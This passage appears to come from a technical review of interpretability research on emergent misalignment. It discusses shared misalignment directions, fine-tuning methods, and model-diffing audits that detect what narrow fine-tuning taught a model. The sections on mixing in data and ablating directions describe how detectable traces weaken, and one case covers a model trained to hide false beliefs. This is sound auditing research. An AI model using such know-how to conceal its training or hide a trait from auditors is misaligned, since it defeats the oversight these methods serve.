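If separate fine-tunes converge, it may be because they all strengthen something the starting model already has. The speaker subspaces that Nadaf extracted from the released 14B model support this explanation. Their average overlap across the four subjects was 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random subspaces. The overlap was similar for every pair, from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports, so no single pair accounts for the result. Code is important here because the original emergent misalignment experiment used it.

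The factor of 657 is less decisive than it sounds. Nadaf's style prompts overlapped across subjects by about 1,026 times the random value, and the topic prompts by about 583 times. Almost any consistent difference between system prompts apparently produces a large factor, because a random subspace in 5,120 dimensions overlaps with almost nothing. The result does show that the released model represents reckless speakers in a partly common way across subjects. The evidence that this shared representation matters for misalignment comes from the experiments that added and removed the subspace.

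*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted directions for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The early directions could steer the finished chat model, and the main results also held in a second model, Apertus-8B.

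Some traits appeared earlier than others. The effect of the evil direction levelled off after about 12 billion tokens of training text, while the humour direction barely worked by the end of pretraining. The directions also changed a great deal. The earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, which is an angle of more than 70°. They must have shared enough with the later versions to affect the same behaviour, but it is loose to call them "the same direction". The study shows that such directions can form early, but it did not fine-tune a model into misalignment, so it does not show that a harmful fine-tune uses them.

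Drake and Eberstadt found that their misalignment direction already separated misaligned from aligned answers in the 32B model before chat training, with an AUC of about 0.89. The value ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across directions from different training runs, and classifiers with shuffled labels performed at chance. They claim only that the direction existed before chat training, because the pretraining text may include answers written by earlier chat models. A model also needs to distinguish good from bad advice to predict text well, so this result doesn't show that the model was inclined to act on the difference.

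OpenAI's 2025 work on persona features reached a similar conclusion in a different model. According to Nadaf, OpenAI found one sparse-autoencoder feature that was active in every misaligned version it examined, and steering with that feature could increase or reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt say GPT-4o already had the feature before fine-tuning. Because the finding does not depend on difference-in-means, it is useful independent support. But the feature belongs to one autoencoder's dictionary, so researchers cannot directly compute its cosine similarity with a direction in another model.

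Nadaf also calculated whether the first training update would raise the log-probability margin for misaligned answers. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, insecure code raised the margin more than the same code in an educational request. The difference was about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared, and ordinary harmless chat raised the margin more than either dataset. The result suggests that the starting model responds slightly to the apparent intent behind the code, but most of the effect is unrelated to intent. The calculation also does not use the persona subspace.

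A link that exists before fine-tuning also need not involve a persona. Nadaf describes a proposal by Minegishi and colleagues (2026) that training on one feature also affects nearby features. Pretraining would have placed these features close together because they often occur together in text. On this account, fine-tunes could move in similar directions because harmful features are close together, without the model representing a general kind of reckless author.

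### What the overlap with the assistant direction implies

Nadaf's persona subspace has an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction that represents the model's role as an assistant. If this is the cosine with the closest vector in the subspace, the subspace accounts for about 32% (0.565²) of the assistant direction's squared length, compared with 0.08% for a random subspace of the same rank.

Much of what looks like a reckless persona could therefore be a departure from the assistant role. The overlap also doesn't show where the structure came from. Pretraining might have taught the model to represent reckless authors, or chat training might have created or sharpened a contrast between the assistant and everyone else. Nadaf's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it used only the finished chat model. If the same extraction found a much weaker subspace in the version before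 chat training, that would suggest chat training had built most of it.

The overlap could also produce some agreement between fine-tunes. If two fine-tunes each moved away from the assistant role with a cosine of 0.565 and otherwise had nothing in common, the cosine between them would be 0.565² = 0.32. This is well above the random-adapter null of 0.11 but far below 0.90, so the overlap could explain only part of the organisms' similarity. It also doesn't explain the removal result, which held when the subspace was perpendicular to the assistant direction.

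### When misalignment stays narrow

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found nearly perpendicular directions in different fine-tunes. They trained models on good answers that would be wrong in another setting. For example, it is sensible to select animals by sex when breeding livestock but not when choosing a person for a job. A second training set covered sharing research data, and its test questions were about the privacy of personal data. The third covered describing dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and its test questions were about people's physical safety.

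The training caused misaligned answers in the matching setting. Across four Llama and Qwen models, their rate rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality questions, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy questions. But on the eight standard emergent misalignment questions, no fine-tuned model exceeded 2.0%.

For each of three fine-tunes, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the average activation over its aligned answers from the average over its misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the starting model's activations produced misaligned answers more often than adding a random vector. But the cosines between the three directions, averaged over all layers, were close to zero. They contrast this with Soligo and colleagues' cosines above 0.8 and conclude that there is no single "evilness" vector behind the three behaviours.

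This is consistent with the evidence for a shared direction in emergent misalignment, because these models never acquired the broad trait. A model that wrongly applies livestock breeding rules to job applicants has not necessarily learned to act as a reckless adviser. The result does rule out the broader claim that every harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning lies along one direction. It also shows that directions from different fine-tunes of the same starting model do not automatically have a high cosine similarity, which makes Soligo and colleagues' result more credible.

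It is an imperfect control for that result because the models differ and each direction comes from answers about a different subject. An average over all layers could also hide agreement in a few of them. The procedures may differ as well, since second-hand accounts of Soligo and colleagues' method conflict. Bakman and colleagues say it compares misaligned answers with aligned ones, and they did the same, while Nadaf says it compares each organism with its starting model.

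The behaviour seems to spread between similar questions rather than through a general persona. The training and test questions had similar activations in the starting model, and fine-tuning shifted both similarly. When Bakman and colleagues added the average shift of the training questions to the starting model, it gave more misaligned answers to the test questions. They also subtracted the test questions' average activation during training. In most cases this substantially reduced the misalignment, and the model still learned much of the training data. Its loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary training.

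### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method can matter as much as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning. They then measured the cosine similarity between each model's shift and the misalignment direction.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
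| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

LoRA moved the model towards the direction, by less as the rank increased, and full fine-tuning moved it away. The raw projections were similar in size, at +15.1 for rank-1 LoRA and −16.1 for full fine-tuning, but the full fine-tune's total shift was about 1.75 times as long as rank-1 LoRA's. Relative to the total shift, the movement along the direction was therefore larger for rank-1 LoRA.

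Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank correction has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it uses the existing misalignment direction as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding without the shortcut. The falling rates in the table fit this account. However, 7B and 14B models trained at the same ranks had low rates throughout, with no peak at rank 1, so low rank alone does not cause the effect.

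Full fine-tuning also moved the chat model away from the direction when the training code was secure. Over four training runs, the average cosine was −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code. The reversal looks like a general effect of full fine-tuning on code in this model, and it doesn't show that the model was avoiding misalignment. LoRA was more selective, with a clearly positive cosine on insecure code and one close to zero on secure code. The direction came from LoRA models, which may somewhat favour LoRA in this comparison.

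Models fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave about 22% misaligned answers, so full fine-tuning does not always move a model away from misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt report that these models moved much more along the misalignment direction than along an unrelated one. They propose that bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment, so learning it changes broad behaviour even when the model has plenty of capacity. How openly harmful the data is doesn't explain the difference, because full fine-tuning on the sports data produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, even though another model rated that data the most openly harmful of the four sets.

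These results limit how far the convergence findings apply. Nadaf compared only LoRA fine-tunes of one 14B model on overtly bad advice, and other methods or data might not produce the same shift. If a study compares a LoRA fine-tune on one dataset with a full fine-tune on another, a low cosine between their directions could be due to the method, the data, or both.

### Why one effective direction does not mean one dimension

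A difference-in-means vector can pass both the addition and the removal test even if the trait has more than one dimension. Suppose dangerous advice has an activation of (4, 0), hostile answers have (0, 4), and good answers have (0, 0). If the two kinds of bad answer are equally common, the difference-in-means vector is (2, 2). Suppose later layers produce a bad answer whenever the activation's two entries add up to at least 3.

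Adding (2, 2) to a good answer's activation gives a sum of 4, so the model gives a bad answer. Removing the component along (2, 2) from (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), whose sum is 0, so the model no longer gives a bad answer. The direction can therefore both produce and suppress the behaviour. After the removal, however, dangerous and hostile answers are still at different points, (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and another part of the network could use that difference.

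According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues also caution that the effectiveness of their own direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. Refusal is a precedent. Arditi and colleagues controlled it with one direction, but Nadaf cites later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found several independent directions and multidimensional cones (ranges of directions) that affect it.

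Drake and Eberstadt's whitened cosines suggest something similar for misalignment. If two directions of equal length each consist of a shared part and an unrelated part of their own, their cosine equals the shared fraction of their squared length. A cosine of 0.27 would mean that the code and medical misalignment directions share 27% of their squared length. By the same calculation, the directions for Nadaf's organisms would share about 90%. Even that would not show that the trait is one-dimensional, because three similar fine-tunes can all move along the same mixture of several components.

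The rank of the weight change is separate from the number of directions in the activations. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the full medical fine-tune's weight change, misalignment rose steadily with the number they kept. The change that produces the trait is therefore spread over many components, but those components could all contribute to one direction in the activations.

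To look for further dimensions, a researcher can remove the first direction, sort the bad answers by subject or type of harm, and compute a separate difference in means for each group. Recomputing the overall difference will not work, because removing the first direction makes the two averages equal. If the group directions recur in new answers, and adding them produces misalignment more often than adding random directions does, the trait takes more than one dimension to describe.

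## Searching when the behaviour is unknown

The methods described so far need examples of the trait, or at least a guess about what it is. An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model may have neither. But an auditor who also has access to the starting model can run both models on text unrelated to the fine-tuning and look for a consistent difference.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues develop this idea into a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on random web pages, and that the shift often reveals the subject of the training data.

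### Comparing the models on web text

Both models read the same 10,000 web texts. For each of the first five tokens, Minder and colleagues compute

dⱼ = average over texts of (fⱼ − sⱼ)

where fⱼ and sⱼ are the fine-tuned and starting models' activations at token j in the middle layer. This gives five vectors, one per position. Differences that depend on the content of a particular text mostly average out, so each vector represents a shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it reads.

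Some models put the same marker at the start of every text. No earlier token can affect this marker, so its activation is identical in all 10,000 texts, and the first vector, d₁, comes from a single comparison. The most informative position varied between models, but later positions, up to the 128th token, generally revealed less.

### Turning a vector into words

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the model's final activation. A model normally predicts the next token by rescaling its final activation and multiplying it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The logit lens does the same to dⱼ, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote if it reached the output unchanged.

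A direction found in a middle layer changes before it reaches the output, because half the layers still have to process it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that a middle layer can represent a concept along a different direction from the last layer, in which case the logit lens returns the wrong words.

Patchscope avoids this problem by having the model do the translation. The fine-tuned model reads a prompt that repeats unrelated words in pairs:

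man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?

At the middle layer, the experimenter replaces the activation at the question mark with a multiple of dⱼ. The remaining layers tend to continue the pattern by repeating whatever the last token represents, so the most likely next tokens indicate what dⱼ represents. Minder and colleagues use three such prompts and keep only tokens that rank fairly high in all of them, which removes words that come from an individual prompt.

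The result depends on the multiple, so a language model chose from 30 values the one that gave the largest set of related words. This favours lists that look meaningful, but the baselines, the average activations of each of the two models, gave far fewer words about the training subject. With the difference vectors, another language model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant at the best position, depending on the model and type of training. Two alternative judges counted fewer tokens as relevant, but both still found more with the difference vectors than with the baselines.

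### Steering with the difference

The vectors can also steer the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues add a multiple of dⱼ at every token while the model answers 20 ordinary requests, using the highest strength that keeps the text coherent. Because the fine-tuned model already has the shift, adding the vector exaggerates it.

For example, they applied the method to a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Patchscope's top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", along with uninformative words such as "these". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model instead began to promote high-growth stocks and suggested tripling the risk. After seeing this evidence and asking the models a few questions, an investigating agent correctly concluded that the training data promoted risky investments and that the fine-tuned model also recommended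 extreme behaviour outside finance.

The search recovered less of the behaviour of a Gemma 3 1B model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. Its training documents recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Patchscope returned "Culinary" and "masterful", and the steered model answered the request for a joke with a cake-baking method. The agent worked out that the training data contained technical cooking instructions, but did not identify that they were wrong.

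### The test on 33 organisms

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | What the model learned | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | One of five sets of false facts | 20 |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Emergent misalignment | 6 |
| A word-guessing game | To give hints about a secret word without saying it | 6 |
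| Lists of numbers written by a model that loves cats | To love cats | 1 |

The investigating agent, GPT-5, received the tokens from both translation methods, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could send a limited number of prompts to the two models before describing what the fine-tuned model had learned. For comparison, other agents received only the unsteered answers and could send up to 50 prompts.

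A second language model with access to the true answer graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject. For emergent misalignment, a grade of 4 required the subject and a statement that the training was unsafe. For false facts, a grade of 4 required some of the facts themselves.

| Evidence | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
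|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly help an agent find the subject without asking the model any questions. The figures for detail are less stable. The paper's abstract claims an improvement of more than 30 times, which is 30% divided by 1%. One of the 33 organisms would be 3%, so the 1% is probably a share of individual runs and rests on one or two successes. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the figures were 60% and 6%, a tenfold improvement.

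The agent also identified the subject of the fine-tuning more easily than the harm in it. When it could not prompt the models, it reliably noticed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six emergent misalignment organisms. Chat-only agents did well on the word-guessing models, which openly start the game.

An auditor without access to the weights can still compare the two models' answers, but some traits don't show up in them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two such methods on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that its user is female. Both detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption.

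### Why the subject appears in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by always predicting text about cakes, and nothing in the training data penalises this.

A simplified example shows the incentive. Suppose 5% of the words in the training documents are about baking, compared with 0.1% in ordinary text, and the model predicts only whether the next word is about baking. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The loss would be as follows.

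| Text | Model always expects 0.1% | Model always expects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baking documents | 0.346 | 0.199 |
| Ordinary text | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Always expecting 5% works better on baking documents but worse on ordinary text. A model that switched between the two policies by subject would do no better on baking documents than one that always expected 5%, so training on those documents alone does not favour learning the distinction. This may also be why the shift is easiest to read at the start of a text, where the model has little context and a fixed guess is most useful.

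To test the explanation on three models with false facts, Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned and starting models on the same text and removed the shift with

f′ = f − (u · f)u + (u · s)u

where u is the unit vector along dⱼ. This is ablation, except that the component along u becomes the starting model's value on the same token instead of zero.

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the training documents and better on unrelated text. Removing it raised the loss on the training documents in all three models. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models but raised it slightly for Gemma. The Gemma result is hard to interpret because replacing that model's activations along control directions had a similar effect.

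As controls, Minder and colleagues used differences between the starting model's activations at two random tokens. These controls are stricter than random vectors because each one reflects a difference that the model itself produces. On the training documents, removing the real shift had a much larger effect than removing a control direction. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good in two models and incomplete in the third, and it covers only organisms with false facts.

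The method of fine-tuning doesn't explain the shift. Most of the organisms used LoRA, but full fine-tuning on the false facts left a slightly stronger trace. Broad training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their versions before chat training and found no clear sign of that training, apart from a few ambiguous Chinese phrases in one model. Models trained on varied questions about medical, food or satellite images had a weak trace, from which the agent could sometimes still identify the training.

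### Mixing in other data

Adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken the shift, because expecting cakes everywhere would then increase the model's loss. In the simplified model, with equal amounts of both kinds of text, always expecting 5% gives an average loss of 0.126, while recognising the subject and adjusting gives 0.103.

Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 web texts into a fixed set of 40,000 false-fact documents for fine-tuning. Even 4,000 web texts made the trace much weaker. With 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steered answers were no more similar to the training documents than unsteered answers were, or only slightly so. Removing the remaining shift also worsened predictions on the training documents about half as much as it did in models trained without web texts.

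The drawback was that the models learned the false facts less well, as measured by multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model reads a true and a false account and picks the more plausible one. 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the trace in Llama 3.2 1B, but belief in the false facts fell too. This drop was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer false-fact documents had the same drawback.

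They also tried concept-ablation fine-tuning, projecting the five difference vectors out of the middle layer throughout training. A substantial trace remained in all three models. Perhaps the models learned to represent the subject along other directions, as happened in some attempts to suppress misalignment.

Later work suggests that mixing hides the trace from this method better than it removes it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their activations. For each possible next token v after a text x, they compute

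Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's score for v − starting model's score for v

They then count how often each token's score is among the 100 that rise most, typically over the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. A token whose score rises consistently can rank highly even if the model would almost never write it.

On a family of cake-baking organisms, Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every ratio of added text to training documents, from zero to two. An agent given these tokens also earned higher grades. However, all the organisms came from one 1.7B model, and the method was compared only with the logit-lens version of activation differences, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. The two papers also share authors, so this is not an independent test.

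A harder case was a 70B model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained further to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matches the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. But they already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list would see tokens such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and have to work out which belief each one relates to.

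### How realistic are narrow organisms?

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms because they know the right answer in advance. If narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace, a method that works on them may fail on a model that acquired a similar trait during ordinary development. Minder and colleagues found the trace even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version before chat training. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, although this difference also included all of the chat training.

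The medical, financial and sports organisms have the same weakness, because they are usually trained only on bad advice. Their clean directions, clear peaks and successful ablations could all be partly due to this uniform data. The findings may still be right for these organisms, but there is reason to doubt that they would be as clear in a model trained on bad advice scattered among millions of other examples.

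Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to make 61 organisms from two 1B models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. One method built the quirk into the data for a chat model's original preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained 96 "student" models on answers from models that already had a quirk.

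Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that model organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This control is important because a model that shows its quirk more often, for example by mentioning Italian food, is easier to catch by any method. *AuditBench* (2026) also compares auditing tools across training methods but, according to Szablewski and colleagues, does not match its models in this way.

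How easily the quirk could be read still varied a great deal, whether the method was steering, the logit lens, a refined version of the logit lens, or a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Organisms with the quirk worked into their original training were often harder to read than those fine-tuned afterwards, and the students were generally much harder. Few other patterns held across quirks, models and reading methods, so a method's score on one organism is a poor guide to its score on another. The results support the warning about narrow organisms, although 1B models with harmless quirks differ considerably from a large model with a dangerous trait.

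Mixing in other data may not be enough to make a model organism realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding chat data only partly reduced the traces in activation differences and left detectable oddities in the models' written reasoning. In cake-baking organisms, which had the most prominent traces, mixing made the activations look less natural.

### A trace of the subject or a cause of the trait

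The words "stocks" and "investments" indicate the subject of the financial organism's training data, but a model trained on sound investment advice might produce the same words. The shift on web text combines everything that training changed, and the subject can easily contribute more to it than the trait does.

Suppose fine-tuning on risky financial advice shifts activations by 3 along a finance direction and by 1 along a recklessness direction. The difference vector is (3, 1), and its cosine with the recklessness direction is only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, so Patchscope would mostly return financial words. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice might add the same recklessness but a different subject. With finance, medicine and recklessness as separate axes, the two models' difference vectors would be (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). Their cosine is only 0.1, although both models shift equally along the recklessness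 direction. Taking the difference in means between bad and good answers to the same questions largely avoids this problem.

The mixing experiment gives some evidence that the trace and the trait are separate. Minder and colleagues retrained the medical, financial and sports organisms with unrelated chat data added. The trace became weaker, and the agent's grades fell, though they stayed above those of the best chat-only agent. Misalignment hardly changed, and the choice of dataset affected it far more than mixing did. If the subject trace were driving the misalignment, weakening the trace should have reduced it. But the experiment isn't conclusive, because part of the trace survived and might still be enough to cause misalignment.

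The ablation experiment also doesn't establish whether the shift causes the fine-tuned behaviour. It showed that the shift helps a model predict documents about its false facts, but it didn't measure misaligned answers or belief in those facts. Steering the fine-tuned model is similarly limited as evidence, because that model already has the trait. A direct test would be to remove the shift from a misaligned fine-tuned model, or add it to the starting model, and have a judge score the answers.

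The trace can also reflect the trait instead of the training text. The cat-loving organism was trained only on lists of numbers, yet its Patchscope tokens included "cat" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions. This result comes from one organism with an unusual kind of training.

A control model helps tell the possibilities apart. To check a suspected finance trace, a researcher can fine-tune the starting model on good financial advice and subtract its shift from the organism's. In the example above, subtracting (3, 0) from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). Petrowitsch and colleagues used such controls for models with hidden behaviours that only a particular prompt triggers, and found that some apparent detections reflected the fine-tuning in general. An auditor who doesn't know the training data can't build the control at first, but can approximate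 it after identifying the subject from the trace.

An auditor who finds no trace of a fine-tuned behaviour can't conclude that the model has none. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing activations or outputs fails when the fine-tuned model behaves like the starting model on ordinary text. If the auditor does find a trace, they can use it to choose a subject to ask about. Questions on that subject and on unrelated ones can then produce the bad and good answers required for difference-in-means, and the auditor can test the resulting direction by adding and removing it.
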